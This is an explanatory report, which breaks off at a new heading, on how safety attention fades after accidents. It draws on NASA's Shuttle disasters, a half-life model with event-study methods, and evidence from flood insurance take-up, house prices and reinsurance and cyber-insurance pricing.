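# How fast safety attention fades after an accident, and what AI labs can do about it

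## What fades after an accident, and how to measure it

After a serious accident, companies, regulators and the public usually pay more attention to risk and spend more on preventing the next one. Much of that increase disappears over the following months and years. Researchers have found this pattern in insurance sales, chemical plants, mines and spaceflight, and it matters to anyone trying to make the lessons of an accident last, including companies that build advanced AI. In this report, an incident is an event that caused harm or could have. An accident is an incident that caused harm, and a near miss is one that did not. Safety attention is the observable time, money and management concern that go into preventing accidents. The baseline is the level of attention expected without the incident.

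NASA, the American space agency, reformed its Space Shuttle programme after one fatal accident and undid some of those reforms before the next. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in a booster joint that had shown problems on earlier flights. A presidential commission blamed NASA's management as well as the joint. NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint, moved control of the programme to its Washington headquarters and opened a safety office there. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to save 3 to 5% of the Shuttle budget each year for five years, because of a feeling that it had overreacted to the commission. In 1996 it moved control of the programme back to Houston, and the headquarters official in charge, Bryan O'Connor, resigned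 over the decision. In February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, a problem that managers had seen many times and had come to treat as a maintenance matter.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that management actions had, over time, undone the changes made after Challenger. The two accidents were 17 years and 87 missions apart. When an organisation loses knowledge or practices it once had, this is usually called organisational forgetting. Warwick, reporting for Flightglobal, quotes the investigators' view that after Columbia the Shuttle could not fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance".

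### Four things that rise

Perceived risk is how likely, and how bad, people believe the next accident to be. Management attention is how much time managers spend on safety. Safety spending is money for staff, equipment and inspection. Actual safety depends on the true chance of another accident and the harm it would do. All four tend to rise after an accident, but they need not fall together.

By the end of the 1990s, perceived risk at NASA was low. In September 2001 a senior official, William Readdy, testified that the agency had cut the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. Mission managers had stopped holding the daily meetings that regulations required during a flight, and the Shuttle budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. It is much harder to tell how actual safety had changed. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had estimated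 the Shuttle's reliability at 97 to 99%. If every flight carried a 1% chance of destroying the vehicle, there would still be about a 42% chance of 87 safe flights in a row, and at 2% the chance would be about 17%. The clean record between the accidents reassured many people, but it was weak evidence of safety. Everyday injury counts don't solve this problem, because process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, can decay while the rate of cuts and falls improves.

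Responses to an accident also fade at different speeds. An inspection protects people only while somebody carries it out, whereas a redesigned joint keeps working after people stop thinking about it. Budgets and contracts last for one or more years. Public interest fades first, and very fast. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, followed daily views of Wikipedia articles about air crashes for 50 days after the peak. The steep first fall typically ended within three to ten days, and neither its length nor its rate depended on how many people had died. A low level of interest persisted afterwards, and for crashes with more than about 40 deaths, it was higher when the first burst had been bigger.

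Attention to hurricanes on Twitter follows much the same pattern. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) found that a storm's hashtag typically reached 90% of its total use within one to four days. The hashtag for Hurricane Maria, which wrecked Puerto Rico's electricity grid in 2017 and caused a long crisis, took 175 days. Judging an organisation's safety attention by the news would therefore underestimate how long it lasts. News attention fades in days or weeks, while NASA's Shuttle spending took most of a decade to run down.

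The standard description of how public attention fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs's 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology". In his issue-attention cycle, few people notice a problem at first. Then the public discovers it with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it. Once people realise what a solution would cost, interest gradually declines and the issue enters a "post-problem" state. Critics have objected that the cycle has too many stages and leaves out how new institutions can keep attention up. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisations were most active on an issue during or just after the peak of public concern. Offices and rules that date from the peak may still be there when the public has moved on. Downs's account doesn't include rates, though, which are needed to compare one response with another.

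### A formula for the fading

The simplest usable model splits the rise into a part that stays and a part that decays. The rise above baseline at time t after the incident is

F + (P − F) × 2^(−t/h)

where P is the first rise, F is the lasting part and h is the half-life. The lasting part is whatever does not fade, often because a rule or contract requires it. The half-life is the time in which the temporary part, P − F, falls by half. At t = 0 the formula gives P, and with each half-life that passes the gap between the current rise and F halves again.

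In an invented example, a company responds to an accident by spending 80 extra hours a month on safety reviews. The extra time falls to 40 hours a month after six months and 20 after twelve. It halves every six months, so if none of it is permanent (F = 0), the half-life is 6 months. If a new contract makes 10 of those hours permanent, the temporary part falls from 70 hours to 10 over the twelve months. That is a factor of seven, or 2.8 halvings, so the half-life is about 4.3 months.

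The same three numbers give two different half-lives, depending on F. The curve with F = 0 passes through all three points exactly. The curve with F = 10 passes through the first and last and predicts 36.5 hours at six months, where the company recorded 40. That 3.5-hour difference is well within the normal error of a time sheet, but after two years the first curve predicts 5 extra hours a month and the second about 11. Anyone who wants to know whether a lesson has lasted has to keep measuring until the temporary part is nearly gone, and an eighth of it still remains after three half-lives.

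The half-life of attention can also change over time. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) found that views of Wikipedia articles about five categories of event fell exponentially for ten or eleven days and then along a power law, with a small bump around the first anniversary. Under a power law, each halving takes longer than the one before. A half-life estimated from the first weeks will therefore underestimate later attention, and the slow tail can be mistaken for attention that will not fade. Published half-lives may also use different definitions. García-Gavilanes and colleagues report the reciprocal of the slope of a logarithmic curve. If the logarithms are natural ones, that is the time in which attention falls to 37% of its starting level, and multiplying it by 0.69 gives the time in which attention halves.

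### Half-life against the time between accidents

Whether a half-life is long or short depends on the time until the next accident. Suppose the rise in safety attention has a half-life of two years and no part of it is permanent. If the next accident comes ten years later, five half-lives will have passed and 1/32 of the rise, about 3%, will remain.

Accidents do not keep appointments. If they come at random at a steady average rate λ, the wait until the next one follows an exponential distribution. The mean share of the rise that remains when it arrives is found by weighting the share left at each moment, e^(−kt) with k = ln 2/h, by the chance that the accident comes at that moment, λe^(−λt), and adding up over all times. The sum comes to

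λ/(λ + ln 2/h)

If accidents happen once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 a year. With a two-year half-life, ln 2/h is 0.347 a year. The mean share is then 0.1/0.447, or about 22%, which is about seven times the share left after a gap of exactly ten years.

The difference comes from the short gaps. If the next accident comes after one year instead of ten, 71% of the rise remains, and if it comes after nineteen years, almost none does. Early accidents therefore raise the average far more than late ones lower it. About 18% of next accidents come within two years, and these account for nearly three fifths of the 22% average. Real gaps are spread roughly like this. Between 1875 and 1951, the gaps between British mine explosions that killed more than ten men ranged from 1 to 1,630 days, with a median of 145 and a mean of about 230.

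| Half-life | Share left after exactly 10 years | Mean share left at the next accident, one in 10 years at random |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | under 0.001% | 7% |
| 2 years | 3% | 22% |
| 5 years | 25% | 42% |
| 10 years | 50% | 59% |
| 20 years | 71% | 74% |

The 22% is not very reassuring, because it averages over lucky and unlucky timing. Half the time, less than about 9% of the rise remains. The formula also assumes that the accident rate stays at λ as attention fades. If accidents instead become more likely, more of them will come late, when little of the rise is left.

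By the same formula, if accidents happen once a decade on average, attention would need a half-life of 6.9 years for an average of half the rise to remain at the next accident. For nine tenths to remain, the half-life would have to be 62 years, which is longer than a career. Making part of the rise permanent is an easier way to keep more of it. If a quarter never fades, the mean share left at the next accident goes from 22% to 42%, with no change in the half-life of the rest.

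### Choosing what to count and finding the baseline

The first step is to choose an indicator that people recorded the same way before and after the accident and cannot easily relabel. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one person holding three safety posts at NASA, so a count of posts would have overstated the number of people overseeing safety. Announced money also misleads. NASA presented a programme of Shuttle safety upgrades to Congress in 2000, then deferred or never approved nearly all of them. Better indicators are hours actually worked, meetings held against the number required, and overdue reviews, which are easy to count and hard to misrepresent. NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the Shuttle, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

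Next comes the baseline, which nobody can observe, because it describes a world without the accident. The usual way to estimate it is an event study, which lines up organisations by the date of their accident and compares their changes with those of a comparison group that had none. The economist Justin Gallagher, for instance, did this for the take-up of flood insurance (the share of households at risk that hold it) in American communities after floods. The calculation at its simplest is

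(organisation after − organisation before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Before the accident, the invented company spent 120 hours a month on safety reviews, and similar companies spent 90. Reviews were becoming more common everywhere.

| Month | Company | Comparison companies | Company's change | Comparison change | Rise above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120 | 90 | – | – | – |
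| 0 | 210 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 6 | 175 | 105 | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| 12 | 160 | 110 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The last column shows the 80, 40 and 20 hours from before. An analyst who skipped the comparison group and used only the company's own change, which fell from 90 hours to 40, would attribute to the accident hours that the whole industry was adding anyway, and so would get a half-life of about ten months instead of six.

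This method relies on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without the accident the company and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount. The second, no anticipation, is that a group's current outcome does not depend on its future treatment, as defined in the software guide *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (2025). Accidents mostly come as a surprise, which makes the second assumption more plausible, but a string of near misses may have raised attention beforehand. The standard check is to run the same calculation on the periods before the accident, where the effect should be zero. Miller (2023) calls this a type of placebo test in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*. Sun and Shapiro warn in *Linear Panel Event Studies* that a failed check cannot show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

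They also point out that the assumptions depend on the scale. The comparison companies went from 90 hours to 110, a rise of 20 hours, or 22%. If the invented company would have grown by the same percentage, its baseline at month twelve was about 147 hours, and the rise above it was 13 hours, not 20. Recalculating the whole table this way gives a half-life of a little under five months. The data can't establish which scale is right, so a study should report both results.

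A single month before the accident is a noisy baseline. A longer baseline averages out the noise but relies more on the assumption that the two groups moved in parallel throughout. In one simulation in *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026), total error was smallest with six periods before the event. According to *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025), if we assume parallel trends only after the event, the last period before it is the only reliable baseline, and only organisations that never had an accident can serve as comparisons. Under the stronger assumption that trends were parallel throughout, earlier periods can also serve as baselines, and organisations whose accident came later can also serve as comparisons.

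Firms in the comparison group hear about the accident and may respond to it too. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The Association of American Railroads soon announced extra safety measures for the whole freight industry, including more sensors to detect overheating wheel bearings (Michigan Public, 2023). Because other railroads had also responded, subtracting their response would make Norfolk Southern's look smaller than it was. Firms in a neighbouring industry or another country look less comparable, but may give a baseline less affected by the accident.

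After removing the baseline, the analyst fits the curve to the rises twice, once with F fixed at zero and once with F free. If the free fit is clearly better and the estimate of F stays stable as later months are added, part of the rise has lasted so far. That part can still disappear in a single step, without fading first. NASA kept control of the Shuttle at headquarters for about ten years, and a plot of that reform made in 1995 would have shown a flat line, but one decision then ended it.

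### Errors, and how to notice them

The most common trap is mistaking more reporting after an accident for more accidents. Vice's *Dozens of freight trains including at least 15 carrying hazardous materials* counted more freight derailments in the news after East Palestine than the 33 of the previous six months, and attributed part of the difference to outlets covering derailments they would once have ignored. But a year after the crash, WHYY's *Railroads say they're making safety changes to reduce derailments* found that official figures for total derailments had improved over the first eleven months of 2023, although the total number of train accidents had worsened. Drug regulators know the effect well. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls it stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias, and lists media attention and regulatory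 warnings among its causes. The test is to compare the voluntary count with one that has a fixed legal threshold, or to look at severity. If reports of minor events double while the count of deaths and large losses stays flat, people are probably reporting more. Later, when staff grow tired of filling in forms, the count drops, and this fall in safety attention can be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

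Regression to the mean makes whatever an organisation did after a bad year look more effective than it was. Suppose a plant averages four injuries a year and by chance has nine. The best guess for the following year is four, whether or not management changes anything, so a new safety programme will seem to have cut injuries by more than half. This bias is a problem when the plant is being studied because of its bad year. Researchers can detect it by looking at several earlier years, which will show the spike against the plant's own average, and by finding other plants that had an equally bad year and did nothing special about it. If those plants improved as much, the programme did not cause the improvement.

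A second incident inside the measurement window makes attention seem to last. Suppose the invented company has a near miss in month nine that adds 30 hours a month, fading at the same six-month half-life. The reading in month twelve is then 41 hours instead of 20, the series runs 80, 40, 41, and an analyst would report a lasting part of about 40 hours where there is none. García-Gavilanes and colleagues ran into this problem in their air-crash data, where some curves fitted badly because of fresh news such as the discovery of the black box. On a logarithmic plot, a second shock appears as a jump followed by a new slope. An analyst can correct for it by modelling both rises or by ending the window at the second incident. Excluding every organisation that had a second incident is worse, because those that remain may be the ones that kept their attention up.

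Companies may also bring forward spending they had already planned. A company that meant to replace its valves in three years may replace them the month after an accident. Its spending rises sharply and then falls, which looks like fading attention, although it spends nothing extra over the four years. Spending brought forward leaves a dip below the baseline when the original purchase was due, which ordinary fading never does. Adding up the rises and dips over the whole period gives the extra money spent, and the capital plan from before the accident, if the company will share it, shows whether the purchase was already planned. The early replacement still gave the company new valves three years sooner, so dismissing the whole sum as an accounting trick is also a mistake.

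## The record in insurance and property prices

Insurance data provide the longest record of how concern about a danger rises and fades, and the best of these data cover floods in the US. Ordinary home insurance there excludes flood damage, so households have to buy flood cover separately, nearly always from the National Flood Insurance Program, which the federal government set up in 1968. Each policy lapses after a year unless the household renews it. Households at risk therefore decide every year whether to be insured, and the programme counts their decisions.

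Price explains little of the change in flood insurance purchases after a flood. The government sets national rates for about ten types of flood zone, and a flood does not alter a home's rate. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013), Justin Gallagher reports that between 1996 and 2005, inflation-adjusted rates rose by an average of 0.61% a year for homes built after 1975 and 1.49% for older ones. If purchases jump after a flood while the price and the long-run odds of flooding stay the same, then either people have come to think a flood is more likely or someone has required them to buy insurance. Both happen, and much of the disagreement between studies is about how much each contributes.

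Flood insurance coverage does track beliefs about risk to some extent. The working paper *Flood Underinsurance* (2024) reports that household beliefs about climate risk are strongly correlated with underinsurance. But Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) found that only 3.9% of homes in the continental US had an active federal flood policy in 2019, so coverage reflects concern among a small minority. Coverage is also a much worse measure of concern after October 2021, when the government began to price each property individually, because purchases since then reflect large price changes as well as changes in concern.

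### Gallagher's floods

Gallagher obtained the programme's records for every policy from 1980 to 2007 and matched them to presidential disaster declarations, which release federal aid to named counties. His main sample runs from 1990 to 2007 and covers 10,841 communities, according to the LSE (2014). Because a declaration covers a whole county, much of which may have stayed dry, he used more than 800,000 claims for damaged public property to identify which towns had flooded. Only 32% of communities in the declared counties counted as flooded.

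He then ran an event study of the kind described in the previous section:

log(policies per person) = effect of years since the flood + community constant + state-and-year constant + error

The community constant controls for fixed features such as a town's position on a river, and the state-and-year constant controls for anything that affected purchases across a whole state in a given year. Gallagher set the year before the flood to zero, so each estimate is a percentage change from that year. His causal reading assumes that, with both constants in place, which towns flood in which year is random.

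Flood insurance take-up was flat in the years before a flood. It rose 8% in the year of the flood, peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level, and then declined steadily. The increase remained statistically distinguishable from zero for nine years. When a town flooded again, the pattern repeated. The response was nearly the same whether a flood caused little damage or a lot, so households do not seem to have been learning how much damage a flood does. These percentages are relative to a low base. If 3.9% of homes have cover, a 9% rise adds roughly one home in 300.

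Nine years is how long the effect took to become too small to detect, not its half-life. If the rise faded exponentially from its 9% peak and became undetectable somewhere between 2% and 1%, the eight years after the peak would contain between 2.2 and 3.2 half-lives, and the half-life would be roughly two and a half to four years. A bigger sample could have tracked the same decline for longer and reported a later return to baseline, so studies of different sizes can report different dates for the same curve.

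Gallagher's two samples gave different fade times. When he defined floods by county and went back to 1980, the rise in insurance take-up took about 15 years to fade, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016). The longer sample let him account for floods before 1980 whose effects were still wearing off. Leaving those floods out made the estimated effect smaller and shorter-lived, so nine years may be a little low. *Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (2022) re-analyzes the county data with a different method, which compares counties with similar flood histories and follows each flood's effect for 15 years. The results were qualitatively similar to Gallagher's.

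Gallagher's most surprising finding was that take-up also rose in unflooded towns that shared a television market with flooded ones. It rose by about 3%, a third of the rise in flooded towns, and stayed up for six years. US television markets can be very large (the Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles), so a town can hear a great deal about a distant flood. Being close to the flood had little effect once he accounted for television. Towns far from the water responded as much as those nearby. They also responded no more strongly when the flooded county was the one whose flood history most resembled their own, though that resemblance should matter to someone using the news to work out their own risk.

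Social networks can spread a flood's effect on insurance purchases even further. The economists Yilan Xu and Sébastien Box-Couillard estimate that after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, social ties to flooded areas led to about 81,000 extra policies over three years in counties that had not flooded, and about 250,000 in those that had. Xu told the University of Illinois that people see flooding on their Facebook feed and think it could happen to them too (Insurance Journal, 2024). Interest in a hurricane on Twitter mostly fades within days, but the insurance purchases it prompts last for years, probably because a renewal notice arrives every year and paying it takes less thought than buying a first policy.

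The reason the rise fades is harder to establish. Gallagher found that a model in which households give less weight to older floods fits the data better than one in which they remember all floods equally. But take-up may also fall because households move. It fell back quickly in towns with growing populations, while in shrinking towns, which have fewer newcomers, it stayed close to its new level. This suggests that people who remembered the flood kept their cover and new arrivals never bought any. Yet when he compared counties with high and low in-migration, the difference was not statistically significant.

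### Cover that people had to buy

Gallagher dated his floods by the presidential declaration, which also makes federal aid available. Households in high-risk areas that accept disaster aid have to buy flood insurance, so this requirement may explain part of the spike. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, tested this on hurricanes along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts between 2001 and 2010. A hurricane in the previous year raised purchases by 7.2%, and the effect was gone by three years after the storm. After accounting for the policies that the aid rules required, she found a voluntary increase of only 1.5%.

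This is a serious problem for using insurance to measure memory, at least in the coastal states, but it cannot fully explain Gallagher's result. Viewers in towns that had not flooded received no aid and still bought cover, and the rise in take-up he found lasted six years longer than the three-year obligation. The cleanest test is to look at places where cover is voluntary. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) found that a declared flood raised take-up in these places by 7% the following year, and that the effect was gone after five years. The same rough calculation as before gives a half-life of about one and a half to two years. The effect faded faster in inland states, and it was substantially larger where there had also been a flood the year before.

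Insurance take-up followed two quite different curves in neighbouring streets after Hurricane Sandy struck New York City in October 2012. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, combined federal insurance policy records for 2009 to 2021 with maps of which buildings had flooded. The official flood zone is land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and many homeowners there must have insurance to keep their mortgages. Sandy flooded 87% of the houses in the zone and 32% of those in the strip up to 250 metres outside it, where the law doesn't require insurance.

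A year after Sandy, a census tract wholly inside the flood zone had about 290 more policies than before the storm, a rise of 45%. By the fourth year the increase had vanished. A tract wholly inside the outer strip gained about 94 policies, a rise of 85% from a much lower base, and kept them. Petkov and Ortega describe the outer strip's increase as lasting a decade or more, though their data end nine years after Sandy, with no sign of decline by then.

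The types of policy explain much of the difference. In the flood zone, 50 to 70% of the rise came from group policies that the government ties to disaster aid and that households must keep for three years. To stay insured after that, households had to buy an ordinary policy at a substantially higher price, and most did not. Outside the zone, 86 of the 94 extra policies were a cheap type that cost around $400 a year and was open only to homes there with few or no past claims.

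So the collapse inside the zone happened mostly because a federal obligation expired. A half-life fitted to those three years would reflect the timing of that rule, not how fast owners forgot the flood. Owners outside the zone had no such obligation. Petkov and Ortega think these owners had underestimated their risk, and that being flooded, perhaps for the first time, permanently changed their minds.

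The contrast has other possible explanations. Owners in the flood zone may also have revised their beliefs but found the ordinary policies too expensive, and a cheap policy is easier to keep whatever its owner believes. New flood maps, published in draft a few months after Sandy, could also have frightened people just outside the old boundary. Petkov and Ortega checked for this by comparing people who bought before the drafts appeared with people who bought after, and found little difference, though they accept that the test is not conclusive. Their evidence also comes from one city and one storm, and Choi and colleagues found that voluntary cover across the country had returned to normal within five years. The two results may be compatible, since a disaster declaration includes many homes that stayed dry, while about a third of the houses in the New York strip flooded. If that is the explanation,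 the effect of an event lasts among the people it actually surprises and fades among those who only hear about it.

National averages also hide a lot of variation. Contreras et al. looked for when each county's purchasing rose after a flood and when it fell back. They concluded that flood memory may be considerably shorter, and vary more between counties, than earlier studies suggested. In California, flood cover peaked soon after the 1997 floods and then declined for more than a decade. The Public Policy Institute of California, quoted in Inkstain's *Flood memory half-life* (2011), attributed this decline to a "flood memory half-life".

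### How long a household keeps a policy

Households can drop flood insurance without the total number of policies falling, because new buyers replace them. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) followed individual policies in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*. Of the 841,000 policies households took out in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. Policies bought between 2001 and 2006 had a median life of two to four years.

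The losses slow over time. The 2001 group took two years to fall by half, and about four more to halve again, to 25%. This is most likely because the least committed buyers leave first, so the remaining group looks increasingly loyal. An organisation that extrapolated from only its first two years of decline would predict about 6% left at year eight, instead of 20%.

After Hurricane Katrina, the worst flood disaster in the programme's history, the number of policies in force rose by 14.3% in 2006, at least three times the usual growth. Households took out about 1.3 million new policies, and 48% of those were still in force three years later, compared with 53 to 57% of the policies bought in each of the three years before.

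Moving house explains some of this, because a policy ends when its owner moves. But the median American stayed in one home for five to six years over this period, longer than the median policy lasted. People with small claims in the first year kept their cover longer than people with none, and those who claimed more than three quarters of their limit dropped it sooner. Some people with these large claims had probably lost the house. Others may have thought that one great flood made another less likely soon, which is a mistake if floods are independent.

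Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people kept cover inside and outside the official flood zone, even though the law requires many owners inside it to buy. Banks check for insurance when they issue a mortgage but may never check again. Kousky, in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, seems to contradict this finding. Of the policies in force in 2012, just under 35% in inland flood zones and 41% in coastal ones had been in place for more than six years, compared with roughly 23% in the lowest-risk areas. However, she counted everyone insured on one date, which overrepresents people who keep their policies for a long time, and her count includes people who bought before 2001. The legal requirement may well help keep a core of long-term policyholders insured while doing little to keep the typical new one.

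### What buyers will pay for a house

House prices also reflect concern about floods, because worried buyers pay less for a home in a flood zone than for a similar home outside it. *Changes in implicit flood risk premiums* (Bin and Landry, 2013) found no such discount in Pitt County, North Carolina, before Hurricane Fran in 1996, a 5.7% discount after it, and an 8.8% discount after Hurricane Floyd in 1999. In later sales, during a quiet period for storms, the discount shrank, and it had essentially disappeared five or six years after Floyd. *Forgetting the Flood?* (Atreya, Ferreira and Kriesel, 2013) studied Dougherty County, Georgia, which had a very large flood in 1994, and found that the discount disappeared after four to nine years, depending on how the model was set up.

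That five-year spread comes from one county, one flood and one team, which suggests that none of these figures is very precise. House prices are also hard to interpret because a flood damages houses as well as frightening buyers. A price recovery may reflect repairs and renovations as much as fading fear of floods.

Looking only at homes that stayed dry avoids the problem. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025) reports that homes the water had not reached lost essentially no further value after the Italian floods of May 2023. Homes at risk were already selling at a 3.5% discount. The paper's hypothesis is that repeated floods build up a memory that single events hardly change, so where prices already reflect the danger, a new flood causes no overreaction that later fades. In Pitt County, by contrast, there was no discount before Fran. The American insurance data don't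 clearly support the hypothesis, because the re-analysis of Gallagher's counties found no significant difference in response between those with many past floods and those with few.

Some responses do not fade in this way because they are physical, or because somebody pays for them to continue. Rickard (2024), in *Inequalities in Insuring Climate Risks*, found that all households bought more insurance when flood risk became more salient, but richer ones were much more likely to raise their homes above flood level, which protects them even after attention fades. Liao, Sølvsten and Whitlock (2025), in *Community responses to flooding in risk mitigation actions*, studied local governments in a federal scheme that scores their flood precautions and rewards high scores with cheaper insurance for residents. Between 1998 and 2019, communities took significantly more precautions after floods, and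 the effect kept growing for up to ten years. By then, household insurance cover in the same country had mostly returned to normal. The scheme's annual discount gives councils a reason to continue their precautions, which households acting only out of worry do not have.

### Earthquake cover in California

The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 killed about 60 people around Los Angeles. In 1996 roughly a third of California's home-insurance customers had earthquake cover, according to the state insurance department. In 2006 about 12% did. This looks like the flood pattern with a steeper fall, and writers on disaster insurance often cite it as an example of that pattern.

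The comparison is weak because the earthquake insurance on offer changed. California law required home insurers to offer earthquake cover too, so after Northridge many of them restricted their sales of home insurance. In 1996 the state set up the California Earthquake Authority to take over most of the earthquake business. Its basic policy had a deductible of 15% of the insured value, and many customers paid more for it than they had for their earlier cover. Some households forgot about the earthquake, and others decided that the new policy was poor value. The take-up figures alone can't separate the two groups, a problem that the flood programme's flat prices avoid.

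### Managers and hurricanes

*Do Managers Overreact to Salient Risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) reports a result for companies that is close to the television result. It examines American firms headquartered near, but outside, an area that a hurricane had struck. The hurricane had not damaged these firms or made another hurricane more likely. Compared with firms further away, they raised their cash holdings by about 0.8 percentage points of total assets over the following year and mentioned hurricane risk more often in their official filings. Cash holdings returned to their earlier level within about two years.

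Holding cash has a cost, and Dessaint and Matray conclude that the increase was a mistake. They also found that American firms in earthquake zones raised their cash after violent earthquakes abroad, which carry no information about earthquake risk in California. Finance professionals with advisers and data made these decisions, so expertise does not seem to protect people from the effect. Their concern also faded at least as fast as that of households. But a cash reserve is one of the easiest precautions to reverse, since a firm can run it down in a quarter without discussing safety.

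### When insurers raise their prices

Insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) also respond to disasters, usually by charging more. Prices often rise and later fall for reasons other than heightened concern and forgetting.

A big disaster uses up reinsurers' capital, the money they hold to pay claims. With less capital they can sell less cover, so the price rises even if nobody's view of the risk has changed, and it falls again when new investors arrive. If reinsurers instead decide that hurricanes are more dangerous than they had thought, the price of hurricane cover should rise and stay up after the capital returns, while the price of earthquake cover should hardly move. The amount of cover sold also helps to distinguish a shortage of capital from greater worry among customers, because both raise the price but the shortage reduces sales and the worry increases them.

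Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell applied this reasoning to about 25 years of American reinsurance contracts in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, and concluded that shortage of capital was the main explanation. Recent prices are consistent with that. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, the broker Guy Carpenter's worldwide index of catastrophe reinsurance prices rose by about 28% at the January 2023 renewals and another 5% a year later. It then fell by about 7% in January 2025 and 12% in January 2026, as the industry's capital reached record levels. Those two falls reversed roughly two thirds of the rise. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because every reinsurer still had Ian in its loss records.

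Changes in belief sometimes last longer. After Katrina, the modelling company RMS, whose software many insurers use to estimate hurricane losses, raised its estimate of average yearly losses in Florida and along the Gulf coast by about 40%. An estimate like this stays in the model until someone revises it, even if people's concern about hurricanes fades.

Cyber insurance comes closest to a pure case of insurers raising prices because they revised their beliefs about risk. In 2020 and 2021 ransomware gangs, which lock companies' files and demand payment, caused insurers heavy losses. In the last quarter of 2021 American clients of the broker Marsh paid 130% more for cyber cover than a year earlier, while the average price of commercial insurance worldwide rose by 13%. Lost capital can't explain the jump in cyber prices, because US cyber premiums came to only a few billion dollars a year in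 an industry with about $1 trillion of capital. Insurers had decided that the risk was much worse than they had assumed, and they were probably right, since attacks had become more frequent.

Prices rose by another 28% over 2022, then fell slowly from mid-2023 through 2025. The rises of 130% and 28% had brought prices to almost three times their late 2020 level, and even three years of falls at 7% a year would leave them at well over twice that level. The falls are also not good evidence of fading concern in this market, because insurers had begun to require protections such as a second login step, which made their customers safer, and competitors had entered a newly profitable business.

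### The estimates side by side

Where a study detected no remaining effect after a certain year, the last column gives that year.

| Who | What they measured | First change | Back to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, towns | Flood policies per person | +9% | 9 years |
| Gallagher, counties | Flood policies per person | +9% | About 15 years |
| Gallagher, dry towns, same TV market | Flood policies per person | About +3% | 6 years |
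| Kousky | Flood policies after hurricanes | +7.2% (voluntary: +1.5%) | 3 years |
| Choi and colleagues | Voluntary flood cover | +7% | 5 years |
| Petkov and Ortega, flood zone | Flood policies after Sandy | +45% | 3 years, when an obligation ended |
| Petkov and Ortega, just outside | Flood policies after Sandy | +85% | Not after 9 years |
| Michel-Kerjan and colleagues | Life of a new flood policy | – | Half gone in 2 to 4 years |
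| Bin and Landry | House-price discount, North Carolina | 8.8% | 5 to 6 years |
| Atreya and colleagues | House-price discount, Georgia | Significant fall | 4 to 9 years |
| *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* | Price of dry homes, Italy | Almost none | – |
| Liao and colleagues | Local governments' flood precautions | Significant rise | Still growing at up to 10 years |
| California insurance department | Share of home customers with earthquake cover | About a third in 1996 | About 12% by 2006, on worse terms |
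| Dessaint and Matray | Cash held by firms near hurricanes | +0.8 points of assets | About 2 years |
| Guy Carpenter | Reinsurance prices after Ian | About +34% over two renewals | About two thirds gone by January 2026 |
| Marsh | US cyber-insurance prices | Nearly tripled in two years | Not by the end of 2025 |

Most of the voluntary responses in the table return to baseline within two to nine years. That range is a reasonable starting point for estimating how long a company's extra concern will last if nothing is done to maintain it, but it is only a guess. A household decides once a year whether to buy insurance, at a known price, and can drop it by not renewing. A company's attention to safety is spread over hundreds of people and several budgets, and some of it goes into equipment that nobody will remove. Insurance also pays for damage without preventing it, so high take-up doesn't make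 a town less likely to flood. The local governments' precautions are the only direct measure of prevention in the table, and they followed a very different pattern from insurance.

Staff turnover could weaken a company's attention to safety as migration seems to weaken a town's attention to flood risk, because people who lived through the accident leave and newcomers never learn about it. However, Gallagher's evidence for migration is mixed, and a company can train its newcomers, which towns seldom do. The result from New York's flood zone applies more easily to companies because it depends on the wording of a rule and hardly at all on psychology. When the government's three-year insurance requirement ended, most of the coverage it had produced ended too. A company that commits to three years of outside safety reviews after an accident should expect most of them to stop in year four unless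 somebody has decided by then to renew them.

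## The record in chemical plants, mines, drug companies and spaceflight

Organisations that have accidents provide much less data than the flood insurance programme, which records millions of similar decisions a year. A chemical company has a few dozen plants, all different, and each may run for years without a serious accident. To study whether accidents make organisations safer, and for how long, researchers have used whatever measures they could get, from questionnaire answers to deaths, so their estimates don't all measure the same thing.

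### How long a safety survey stays useful

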